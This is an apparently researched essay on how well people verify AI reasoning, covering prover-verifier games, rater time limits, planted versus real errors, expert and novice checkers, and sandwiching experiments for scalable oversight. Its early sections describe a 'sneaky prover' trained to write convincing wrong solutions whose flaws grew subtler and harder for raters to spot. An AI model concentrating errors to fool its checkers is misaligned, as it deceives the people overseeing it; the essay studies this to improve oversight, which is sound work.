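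Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because a reward that put correctness first trained less well. They suspect that under the correctness-first reward, the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning anything about the mathematics.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes examples of how the sneaky prover's errors changed over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from the first round multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. One from the third round gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15, then multiplies 15 by 5. The arithmetic in the second solution is correct, so a rater has to compare the solution with the problem to find the mistake.

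Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When it had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover's text degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover also led to solutions that were hard to follow.

### What raters managed in 45 seconds

For the main human test, Kirchner and colleagues collected solutions from the starting model, from the correctness-only model at two points in training, and from the helpful prover at the end of each round. They took at most one correct and one incorrect solution per problem from each and gave every rater a balanced mix.

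The 75 raters were paid contractors. They had 45 seconds to read a problem and its solution and click "True" or "False", without scratch paper, a calculator, a chatbot or the internet. The instructions told them to be lenient about language and to guess if time ran out. Nobody told them whether their verdicts were right, and each worked for four hours at most to limit learning and fatigue. The researchers excluded four raters who did no better than chance. The researchers collected 15,983 verdicts, more than 200 per rater.

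Raters reliably distinguished the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. After the model was trained only for correctness, raters became less accurate and took longer to reach correct verdicts. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong.

With the helpful prover, raters became more accurate and faster from round to round. By the end, they did about as well as they had on the starting model's solutions, while the prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model. So the game let the model improve without making its solutions harder to check, but it did not make them easier to check than at the start.

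This also came with lower accuracy for the prover, a drop that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the prover solved 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the correctness-only model.

The training used no human judgment, so the improvement over the rounds suggests that text a small model can check is also easier for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues found this transfer surprising. The evidence is a trend over a few rounds, and the style of the solutions also changed during those rounds. The method may also need its sneaky role, since raters' accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds when the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. But that result comes from a smaller and weaker pilot study.

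### Reading time and answer labels

The correctness-only solutions grew longer, but the limit stayed at 45 seconds. Adults typically read nonfiction silently at about 240 words per minute, so a 250-word solution takes about 63 seconds. In 45 seconds a rater can read 180 words, including the problem. The example problem that Kirchner and colleagues gave their raters, about the combined weight of several animals and a container, is 57 words long. That leaves time for 123 words, or 49%, of a 250-word solution. Raters would get through even less, because checking sums takes longer than reading prose.

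Suppose raters catch every error in the part they read and approve a solution if they find none. If errors are equally likely anywhere in the text, raters catch 49% of the wrong 250-word solutions and approve all the correct ones. On a balanced set, 25% of their verdicts are wrong. If the solutions were 160 words long and just as clear, raters would read 77% of the text and 12% of their verdicts would be wrong. Length alone could therefore double the share of wrong verdicts. It probably isn't the whole explanation, since the later correctness-only solutions were hard to understand even when read slowly. To separate the effects of length and clarity, researchers could compare solutions of equal length or allow more time for longer ones.

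But short texts are not always easier to judge. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge AI answers to critical-thinking questions. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, so even the longest takes less than 40 seconds to read at 240 words per minute. Using a statistical model, they estimated that participants rejected 25% of the wrong answers when these were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long. Only seven answers were wrong, two or three of each length, so the differences may come from the particular questions.

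The OpenAI experiment told raters to judge the whole solution but scored their verdicts against the correctness of the final answer, so it penalised raters who rejected bad reasoning behind a right answer, as in the triangle example. Training only for correctness produced unintelligible solutions with right answers, so some of the measured fall in raters' accuracy may reflect sound judgment.

Sun and colleagues' data suggest how large this effect could be. They altered solutions so that the final answer stayed the same but the reasoning failed, by removing or shuffling steps, withholding a premise from the problem, or replacing the argument with a circular one. Participants marked down 74.5% of these solutions. If a fifth of the right answers in a balanced set rested on such reasoning, equally careful raters would lose about 7 points of measured accuracy for noticing the flaws. The figure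 would vary with the kind of flaw, because participants were close to chance when a step was missing. Some readers would not count a skipped step as an error.

The choice of problems may also have affected the comparison. Kirchner and colleagues could only use problems for which a model produced both right and wrong solutions, which excluded about a third of the problems in each round. As in Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, a more accurate model is probably left with harder problems. This could explain part of the fall for the correctness-only model. It also makes the helpful prover's result more impressive, because raters improved even as the prover became more accurate and its remaining problems probably got harder.

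### Did the sneaky solutions fool people?

In their abstract, Kirchner and colleagues report that people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. If so, the training that makes honest solutions easier to check also produces a model better at deceiving people. But this result comes from the pilot study, which had only ten raters and a one-minute time limit.

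These raters saw the solutions in order over a month, starting with the earliest round. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed for this reason, because learning or fatigue may have affected the verdicts. Learning would have hidden some of the decline by making raters better at catching later errors. Fatigue or boredom would have made them worse and could have produced the whole decline. If most of the solutions were wrong, which is what a sneaky prover is trained to produce, a growing tendency to click "True" would also have caused a decline, without any change in sensitivity.

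Some separate evidence suggests that the errors became subtler. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 score small portions of the sneaky solutions. The worst portion of each solution continued to score very low, while the average score rose over the rounds. The flaws were therefore concentrated in fewer places, and a rater who reads only half of a solution is more likely to miss a single flaw than to miss every one of several. Testing whether people missed more flaws would require repeating the main experiment with sneaky solutions from all rounds in random order.

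### Later experiments on training and time

Kim and Lee tried to remove the legibility tax by splitting the prover into two models, a solver and a translator. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky version of the translator receives the correct answer and argues for a wrong one.

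With small open models, the solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator's versions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single prover trained in roughly OpenAI's way. The researchers ran no human experiments. The translator's solutions became shorter and more structured, which might help a rater with 45 seconds, but nobody has shown that this helps people find errors.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) varied the time pressure itself in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. People chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules. Some saw an AI recommendation before deciding, and others only after making a first choice of their own. In an experiment with 316 participants, half of the design used a timer. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first followed wrong advice more than those in the other conditions,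 but this difference did not appear without the timer. A reasoning trace also presents the model's conclusion before the rater has reached one, so ratings made under a tight limit may partly measure how readily people go along with that conclusion.

In an earlier experiment, 159 participants worked with and without the timer in alternating blocks. Once they had worked under time pressure, their behaviour changed little when the timer disappeared. Researchers who compare several limits to plot a full curve should therefore assign different people to each limit.

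Letting raters stop when they are ready can't replace setting a time limit. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of AI-generated disinformation, people who took longer than the median of 34 seconds judged whether content was true with 74.1% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for faster people. This difference doesn't show that another half-minute would have helped the faster group, because the slower participants may have been more careful people. The paper reports the difference as exploratory.

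Self-paced studies show whether an improvement is in speed or accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for the traces of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Under a strict time limit, the gain in speed might have appeared as a gain in accuracy. Studies that report only speed or only accuracy can therefore give different results for the same display.

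Organisations could use the full curve to decide how to spend reviewers' time. If 10% of solutions are wrong, and each is 250 words long with the same assumptions about reading as before, a reviewer who spends 45 seconds on each gets through 80 in an hour and catches about four of the eight errors. A reviewer who reads everything takes 77 seconds per solution and covers only 47, but catches all of the four or five errors in them. Checking fewer solutions completely is slightly better here, because each problem takes 14 seconds to read before any checking begins. But the other 33 solutions go unread, and the organisation has to treat them as unchecked.

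### The five-minute rule in Humanity's Last Exam

Experts work under time limits too. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Contributors supplied an answer and a written rationale with each question. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that reviewers with graduate degrees then examined the questions in two rounds, with one to three reviews per question in the first. The reviewers did not have to verify the full accuracy of a rationale if that would take more than five minutes.

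FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for science, later audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions using human experts and its own software. It found that published research directly contradicted about 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* links the errors to reviews that lasted only a few minutes. Scale AI's own check found an error rate of 18%, so even careful reviewers disagree about how many answers are wrong.

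Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI required a verdict at 45 seconds, but the five-minute rule let reviewers pass a question without finishing the check. Questions with the longest rationales were therefore the least likely to be fully checked. The first round of review was also meant mainly to help contributors write precise questions, and catching wrong answers was at most a secondary purpose.

The audit cannot show how many errors a longer review would have caught, because no comparable set of questions went through one. The filtering before review probably also raised the share of questions with wrong answers. The organisers kept only questions that leading AI models failed, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the contributor's answer is wrong. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 went on to review. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong answer attached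 and the models disagreed with all of those answers, about 3,500 of the questions that reached reviewers, or 27%, would have had wrong answers.

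## Do planted errors show whether people catch real ones?

Researchers who plant errors know how many there are, so they can calculate what share raters catch. The auditors of Humanity's Last Exam couldn't do this because they didn't know how many wrong answers they had missed. The catch rate for planted errors applies to real ones only if people find the two kinds about equally hard to spot.

### How researchers plant an error

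The method starts with reasoning that someone has confirmed to be correct. For *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4 write chains of reasoning about the morality of everyday situations. They read all 800 chains and replaced any that skipped a critical step, contained a contradiction or included an invented detail.

Next, the researchers change one step. In the triangle example, they could change the hypotenuse from 13 cm to 16 cm. They also have to decide whether to update the later steps to match. If step 4 still uses 13, raters get a second clue because the two steps disagree. If step 4 uses 16, the trace is consistent but ends in 33 cm, and a rater who knows the triangle can reject that answer without reading the steps.

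The planted change also has to make the reasoning wrong. Deleting an aside would not do that, so Park and colleagues had a model pick out sentences that the conclusion depended on.

Language models often write the planted errors too, and people then have to check them. For part of *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of five datasets of correct and flawed reasoning, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 corrupt 187 worked solutions in subjects such as mathematics, physics and finance. Only 95 passed manual review. Some were rejected because the original solution was mistaken or too brief to verify, and others because GPT-4 had not introduced a reasonable error. Four of the 95 still reached the right answer by coincidence. Errors planted in computer code are easier to check, because researchers can run the altered program and see whether it fails its tests.

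The researchers then mix the altered items with unaltered ones. Raters say whether each item contains an error and, in most studies, which step is wrong. The detection rate is the share of planted errors that raters catch, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered items they flag as wrong. Other researchers have planted errors in journal manuscripts to test reviewers, and Lim and colleagues planted them in reasoning traces to compare six layouts.

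### Nine wrong solutions and one correct one

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues used planted errors to test whether a better display helps people check reasoning. After excluding four students with extreme response times, they had 125 undergraduates, who each used one of four interfaces. One showed the solution as plain text, one revealed highlighted text a step at a time, one presented the solution as pseudo-code, and one drew it as a graph with arrows between the quantities. All but the plain-text interface also listed the key numbers from the problem beside the solution.

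The solutions were for grade-school mathematics problems and had four to seven steps. The errors came from an existing dataset with nine types of error, including miscalculations, missing steps, wrong units and values miscopied from the problem. Each student judged ten solutions, one with each type of error and one correct, without a time limit.

| | Plain text | Step-by-step text | Pseudo-code | Graph |
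|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 s | 59.5 s | 60.1 s | 57.9 s |

Students scored below 90% with all four interfaces, and a student who answered "wrong" every time would have scored 90%. The interactive interfaces could therefore have raised accuracy just by making students more willing to answer "wrong". Suppose students can tell wrong solutions from correct ones equally well with every interface, with a d' of 1.5. If they flag 73% of wrong solutions and 18% of correct ones with plain text, and 88% and 38% with the graph, their accuracies match the reported ones to within half a point. In that case, the graph would have raised accuracy only by making students flag more solutions, and it would have doubled the false alarms.

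The false-alarm rates could rule this out, but there were only 125 verdicts on correct solutions, or about 31 per interface. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions per student, which they thought would cause fatigue. But they could have kept ten solutions per student, made five of them correct, and given different students different error types. Each error type would still have received about 69 verdicts, down from 125, and correct solutions would have received 625.

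Asking students to name the faulty step partly solves this problem. A student who always answers "wrong" and picks a step at random would be right only 14% to 25% of the time, far below the reported rates. Students could also detect many errors by working out the answer themselves and comparing, but they would still have to read the steps to find the faulty one. Their success at locating errors is therefore good evidence that they checked the reasoning.

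Localisation rates cannot show how often students objected to correct solutions, because a correct solution has no faulty step to name. They also depend on each student's criterion for answering "wrong", because the interface asked for a step only after that answer. A student with a vague suspicion about step 3 got credit for it only if they answered "wrong". The paper does not state whether its localisation rates include errors that students missed altogether.

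Students who noticed that nearly every solution was wrong may also have searched harder for errors. Recchia and colleagues saw a possible example when clinicians judged GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions. After the first 149 questions, they told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of the set right. After that, the one clinician who judged every question agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often. The nine clinicians who shared the second review showed no such change. The questions before and after the announcement also differed, so this is weak evidence.

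The interface study's statistics also contain a mistake. The paper gives the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for accuracy, localisation and response time. H is the Kruskal–Wallis statistic, which measures how much several groups differ when all their results are ranked together. Three different outcomes would almost never produce the same value to two decimal places, so at least two of the results are probably copying errors. The response-time result is the least believable, because the groups' average times differ by at most 7 seconds while the standard deviations are around 40 seconds.

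In pairwise tests, all three interactive interfaces beat plain text on both accuracy and localisation, although the accuracy result for step-by-step text was borderline (p = 0.047). The interactive interfaces did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy, so the study does not show that the graph is the best of them.

### Which planted errors do people miss?

Park and colleagues kept raters from learning the base rate of errors by showing each person only one item. They recruited 800 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw an image with a short description of a situation, a chain of reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

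The researchers varied the reasoning and the verdict separately. The reasoning either was clean or had one of three planted errors: an omission (a missing premise or step), a contradiction, or a hallucination (a detail that is not in the image or the description). Half of the verdicts matched the label in the source dataset, which records the majority view of human annotators. Each combination had about 100 participants.

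| Planted error | Reported an error when the verdict matched the label | Reported an error when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

People reported more errors when the verdict went against the majority view, but they also raised more false alarms. They became more willing to report an error but no better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, so the increase does not show that they read more carefully when they disagreed with the conclusion. For contradictions, d', which measures how well people tell the two apart, was 1.88 when the verdict matched the majority view and 1.53 when it did not. For omissions, it was 1.25 and 0.56. The apparent fall in d' is uncertain because the 4% false-alarm rate comes from about four people.

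Park and colleagues suggest that some participants took their disagreement with a verdict as evidence of an error in the reasoning. This may have been reasonable, because reasoning that leads to a verdict most people reject may leave out something important, even if it passed the researchers' checks.

Across both kinds of verdict, participants detected 39.4% of omissions, compared with 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of hallucinations. Contradictions and invented details are in the text, but to catch an omission, a reader has to work out what the conclusion requires and notice that it is missing.

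People often leave obvious premises unstated, so a reader may fill in a missing one without seeing anything wrong. Park and colleagues accept that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. The low detection rate may therefore partly reflect disagreement about what counts as an error.

The wording of the question probably matters too. A model caught 31% of the omissions when the researchers asked it the same general question they had asked people, and 79% when they gave it definitions of the three error types, with the same 20% false-alarm rate. People might also catch more omissions if they knew that a missing premise counted as an error, but the study did not test this.

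Park and colleagues also varied the tone by adding words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Their trust in the system barely changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 on a seven-point scale. Confident wording seems to make people report fewer errors without raising their stated trust in the system.

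It is less clear how many real errors the tone makes people miss. The paper describes the rates for the three tones as averages over the three error types, but they are too low for that. They average 46%, while detection of the three error types averages 58%. Including chains with no planted error would give an expected average of about 48%, so the tone rates probably include them. Some of the drop may then come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement.

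Failing to notice omissions would matter most if models made them often. Park and colleagues report that omissions are the most common error in the output of six models, occurring in 56–68% of the chains they examined. But according to the appendix, only 23% of GPT-5.2's chains contained any error, so the 56–68% may be the share of errors that were omissions. The 23% is also doubtful, because a model labelled the chains, and with the same prompt it flagged 20% of chains that people had confirmed were clean. A set of almost entirely sound chains would therefore produce nearly the same result.

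### How real errors differ

Real errors often look different from planted ones. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) planted calculation errors in model reasoning, then examined 74 incorrect chains that GPT-4 had written without planted errors. Only 7 contained a calculation error that carried through the reasoning like the planted ones. A rater's score on the planted errors would be of little use in predicting whether they would catch the errors in the other 67.

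Artificial errors may also look realistic to a researcher but be unrepresentative of real ones. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) studied programs that models wrote to contain the kinds of mistakes students make. Annotators rated these mistakes more plausible than real students' mistakes, with averages of 4.27 and 3.78. The artificial programs tended to contain a single recognisable misconception, while the real mistakes were more diffuse.

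A real argument may contain several errors. In one *FindTheFlaws* dataset, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both possible answers to 113 questions on law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Experts then checked every sentence for flaws. The surgical arguments averaged about 11 sentences, and both reviewers considered 2.7 of them flawed. For Lojban, the figure was 5.7 out of 10. The models had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which probably increased the number of errors, but nobody chose where to put them.

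When a trace contains several errors, researchers need a rule for which one a rater must locate. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), at least three annotators read each trace and stopped at the first incorrect step, and the majority label was used. This gives every flawed trace one correct location, but it can penalise good judgment. A rater who lets a minor slip pass in step 2 and objects to a serious mistake in step 9 would be marked wrong.

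Experts often disagree about whether a sentence is flawed. In the surgical arguments, at least one of the two reviewers objected to 1,077 sentences, but they agreed on only 598. Recchia and colleagues label the other 479 "ambiguous". Researchers can leave these out, but the test then contains only errors clear enough for two experts to notice independently, which probably makes it easier than real checking.

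Experts can still disagree with the answer key when they have more time. The clinicians who judged GPT-4's medical answers spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and could search online. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the answer in the key. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or medical practice differed between the United Kingdom, where most of the clinicians worked, and the United States, where the exam came from. They excluded these questions from their main results.

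### Errors that spread through long traces

Long traces make it harder to decide where an error is. *When the Chain Breaks* presents ReasonDiag, a tool that flags suspicious sentences in a trace and shows which later sentences depend on them. To test it, the researchers labelled 13 traces containing 2,030 sentences, of which 1,171 made a checkable claim. Ten annotators shared the work and discussed their disagreements, and one of the researchers made the final decision. The new labels also include mistakes that the model later corrected, which an earlier set of labels for the same traces had left out.

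One trace used in the user interviews was a 97-step calculation. The model borrowed from the thousands digit but did not reduce it. It then kept reaching impossible values, such as a digit equal to 10, and went back to adjust earlier digits. A rater could reasonably identify the original slip, one of the impossible values or a failed correction as the error.

In another trace, about baseball statistics, the model first presented some figures as uncertain, then later repeated them as established facts without any new evidence. The initial uncertainty was appropriate, so the mistake lies in the unsupported shift to certainty. Planting a single false sentence would not reproduce this kind of error.

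Sixteen people used ReasonDiag to examine both traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating faulty steps. The researchers did not measure whether participants found the errors, so the study provides no detection rate for real mistakes. The tool caught 80% of the labelled errors on average, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Participants had more trouble explaining an error than finding it, especially when the mistake was logical and they could not settle it by looking up a fact.

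### When raters disagree about the reason

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tested whether raters could agree on why a model had failed. He looked at solutions to mathematics problems in 11 languages for one type of failure, in which the model notices an important detail, then drops or misuses it. Claude Sonnet 5 inspected the solutions, and native speakers judged 179 of them. The native speakers agreed almost perfectly with Claude on whether the answer was correct (kappa = 0.932). Their agreement on whether a wrong answer involved this type of failure was close to chance (kappa = 0.093).

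People can label the reasons for real failures fairly consistently. When a second group of native speakers judged the same wrong answers, the two groups agreed with a kappa of 0.659 on the 121 cases where both gave a definite label. Beesetty then gave Claude the same instructions as the people, and Claude's agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on those cases, so most of the original disagreement came from Claude's prompt.

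The second group still marked 21 of the 142 wrong answers as unclear. In the full dataset, Claude found evidence of multiple types of failure in half of the 1,546 wrong solutions. Each solution could have only one label, so changing the order in which the classifier checked for the types moved the share of failures labeled "noticed and dropped" from 26% to 76%.

Mistranslated problems caused some of the failures. In two problems about dogs, the Bengali and Chinese translations omitted the words saying that one owner's puppies had spots. The question asked what percentage of the puppies were spotted. The correct answer to the translated version was 11%, but the answer key gave 89%, so models that solved the problem as written were marked wrong. Researchers who plant an error in reasoning they have checked are less likely to mark correct answers wrong.

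### Comparing planted and real errors directly

Suppose reviewers find 8 of 10 planted errors in a set of traces, along with 4 real ones. If the two kinds are equally easy to find, the reviewers caught 80% of the real errors, so there were 5 and one remains. If the reviewers catch 40% of real errors, there were 10 and 6 remain. Researchers cannot tell from the planted errors which of these is true.

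*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) makes the closest direct comparison between planted and real errors. The researchers, at OpenAI, were training models to find mistakes in code and used two sets of bugs for testing. One set contained bugs that contractors had inserted into ChatGPT's programs. The other contained bugs that ChatGPT had produced and a contractor had caught during routine rating. The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average.

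This does not show that planted errors are harder than real ones in general, because both sets were selective. The researchers asked contractors to make the inserted bugs subtle and to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The natural bugs were all ones that a person had already noticed, so that set excluded any bug that people always miss. Such bugs probably exist, since the trained critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT answers that contractors had rated "flawless".

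The mix of planted errors affects the measured detection rate, even when each error is realistic. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants detected 58% of the planted errors when each type had equal weight. If 60% of real errors were omissions and the rest were split evenly between contradictions and hallucinations, the same detection rates for each type would give an overall rate of 51%. To make this correction, researchers need to know how common each type is in practice, which requires a reliable set of real errors.

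Planted errors can be less realistic when the goal is to compare two interfaces, because only the interfaces' ranking has to be the same for planted and real errors. The ranking can still differ if an interface helps with only some kinds of error. A list of the numbers in a problem makes it easier to catch a miscopied value, but it may not help people notice a missing premise. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between interfaces for any single error type, but with about 31 verdicts per type and interface, they could easily have missed a real difference.

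A better test would give the same raters planted and real errors, matched by type and length, and would find the real ones without relying on people to notice them. The synthetic school problems that Puduppully and colleagues used are a possible starting point, because their checking program could collect many of a model's own mistakes, including ones people might miss.

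## Do experts verify better than novices?

The choice of rater changes what a study measures, even with the same traces and errors. If a trace gives 16 as the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs 5 and 12, a rater who remembers the 5-12-13 triangle can catch the error from subject knowledge. A rater who has never seen that triangle can catch it by squaring 16 to test the step, which takes practice at checking, and a calculator helps if they are bad at arithmetic. Experts tend to have more knowledge, more practice and better tools than novices, so a simple comparison of the two groups cannot show which advantage matters. This matters to an organisation that needs reviewers because it can buy tools and perhaps train people to check, but it cannot quickly give them an expert's subject knowledge.

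### Mathematicians and students reading the same proofs

Elementary proofs help separate knowledge from practice, because novices can know most of the mathematics involved. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students as they judged, with no time limit, whether six short proofs were valid. Three of the proofs contained clear mistakes, and the validity of the other three was open to dispute.

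| | Rejected the clearly flawed proofs | Rejected the disputed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 36 of 36 verdicts (100%) | 18 of 36 (50%) |
| Students | 26 of 54 (48%) | 28 of 54 (52%) |

None of the six proofs was indisputably valid, so the study has no false-alarm rate, and a rater who rejected everything would have matched the mathematicians on the flawed proofs. If the mathematicians had just been stricter than the students, they would probably have rejected more of the disputed proofs too, but both groups rejected about the same share. The students rejected flawed and disputed proofs equally often, which suggests that they could barely tell them apart.

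Lack of knowledge explains only part of the gap. One flawed proof relies on the claim that any number leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves a remainder of 1. The number 9 refutes this, because its only prime factor is 3. Any of the students could have tried 9, but 8 of the 18 accepted the proof.

Students and mathematicians did not differ significantly in reading time, at roughly two minutes per proof. Students spent 55% of that time looking at formulae, compared with 45% for mathematicians. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, and Inglis and Alcock think they were working out the unstated reason each line follows from the one before. That habit should help a rater notice a missing premise, the type of planted error that people missed most often in the study by Park and colleagues.

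Four of the six proofs came from an earlier study, *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, in which Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight American undergraduates taking a course on writing proofs. All four arguments are meant to show that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too, but Selden and Selden count only one of them as a proof. On first reading, the students got 15 of 32 judgments right and 8 wrong, and were unsure about 9. By the end of the interview, which took about an hour, they had 26 right (81%).

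Part of this rise comes from the scoring, because the interviewer stopped accepting "unsure" as an answer. On first reading, 65% of the definite verdicts were right. All eight wrong verdicts accepted a flawed argument, so these students were too trusting. They would have scored higher, at 75%, by rejecting every argument.

The interviewer also taught the course. She never told the students whether an argument was valid, but she asked questions, such as where a symbol had come from. A question like that can point towards the flaw, so the final scores don't show what students could do alone. The scores still suggest that the students had much of the knowledge they needed but had not applied it.

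Being able to solve the problem may help with checking too. One of the arguments proves the converse of the theorem. It assumes that n is a multiple of 3 and shows that n² is. Only two students noticed this, and they were the only two who had proved the theorem themselves at the start of the interview. But one of them misread a different argument, apparently because it reminded her of a false start in her own attempt.

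Novices may also reject a flawed argument without finding the flaw. Weber (2008) cites a study in which 6 of 13 students rejected a flawed proof, but only 2 of them gave a valid reason. A comparison based only on verdicts of "valid" or "invalid" will therefore tend to understate the difference between experts and novices.

### Experienced reviewers miss most planted errors

Reviewers for scientific journals have both subject knowledge and practice. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. They sent each reviewer three manuscripts over several months, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in it. *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each manuscript. On average, reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the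 first manuscript, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

The average review took almost two hours, so haste is not an obvious explanation. A second reviewer would not solve the problem either. If two reviewers work independently and each finds 29% of the errors, together they find at most about half, and probably fewer, because reviewers tend to find the same errors. More than 60% of them noticed the biased assignment of patients to treatments, so they must have caught the other major errors much less often.

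These hit rates count what reviewers wrote down, which may be less than what they noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from an earlier BMJ test described listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable and offering to look further if the editors wanted more. This is a sensible way to review a bad paper, but the test scored the reviewer as missing five of the eight planted errors. Every manuscript in the published figures also had planted errors, so the figures can't show how often reviewers object to sound work.

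Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned the reviewers to a training workshop, a self-taught training package or no training. According to a summary from the non-profit ASAPbio, both trained groups found more major errors than the untrained group soon afterwards, but the benefit had disappeared six months later. Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often. Without a sound manuscript for comparison, researchers cannot tell whether the training made reviewers better at recognising errors or just more willing to object.

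Other studies of training measure the quality of the review. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, combined four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on quality, although the results varied widely between trials. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared 306 experienced reviewers using editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews. According to the overview *Peer Review*, they found no type of formal training or experience that predicted performance.

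These studies show that credentials are a poor way to choose among qualified people, but expertise may still matter. All 306 reviewers already worked for a specialist journal, so the study compares experts with other experts. Editors can also give a high rating to a thorough and courteous review that misses the main error. Instead of relying on credentials, researchers who need expert raters could test candidates on a few traces with known errors, mixed with sound ones.

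### Answering a question and checking an answer

The peer-review studies included only experts. GPQA, a 2023 benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, compares experts with capable outsiders, but on a different task, answering questions. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, although they spent more than 30 minutes on average and could search the web freely. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so web access did little to replace subject knowledge.

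These people were answering questions, and nobody showed them a model's reasoning to check. Still, their scores give a baseline for verification. Suppose a rater works out an answer alone and accepts the model's answer only if the two match. If the rater is right with probability s and spreads any mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, then:

P(accept a correct answer) = s

P(accept a wrong answer) = (1 − s)/3

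Outsiders, with s = 0.34, would accept 34% of correct answers and 22% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 56%. Experts, with s = 0.65, would accept 65% and 12%, for a balanced accuracy of 77%. The 31-point gap in answering therefore produces a 21-point gap in checking before anyone reads the model's reasoning.

Reading the reasoning could raise or lower the outsiders' accuracy. A trace might cite a fact that they can look up, and checking a specific claim is easier than finding the right claim to search for. It might also lead them to believe a claim that an expert would recognise as false. An outsider who scored 70% with the trace would still be below the experts but would have gained 14 points from it, whereas an expert who scored 77% might have gained nothing.

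GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset on which AI developers often report results, is less suitable for estimating the gap between experts and outsiders. It includes a question only if both experts answered it correctly and most of the outsiders got it wrong, so much of the gap on this subset comes from the selection. Researchers who use Diamond for a verification study need to measure their own raters' answer-only accuracy instead of taking it from the benchmark.

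### Sandwiching

Researchers can use a gap like this to test how well people oversee a model that knows more than they do. In a sandwiching experiment, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, the model is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than the experts who judge the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the procedure. The non-experts use the model and an oversight technique to try to complete a task reliably and build justified confidence in the result. The experts supply the ground truth but don't help during the task. The researchers then improve the technique and run the experiment again.

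In the first trial, participants simply talked to the model about two sets of hard questions before giving their own answers. According to the summary in *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024), people with the model did better than either the people or the model alone.

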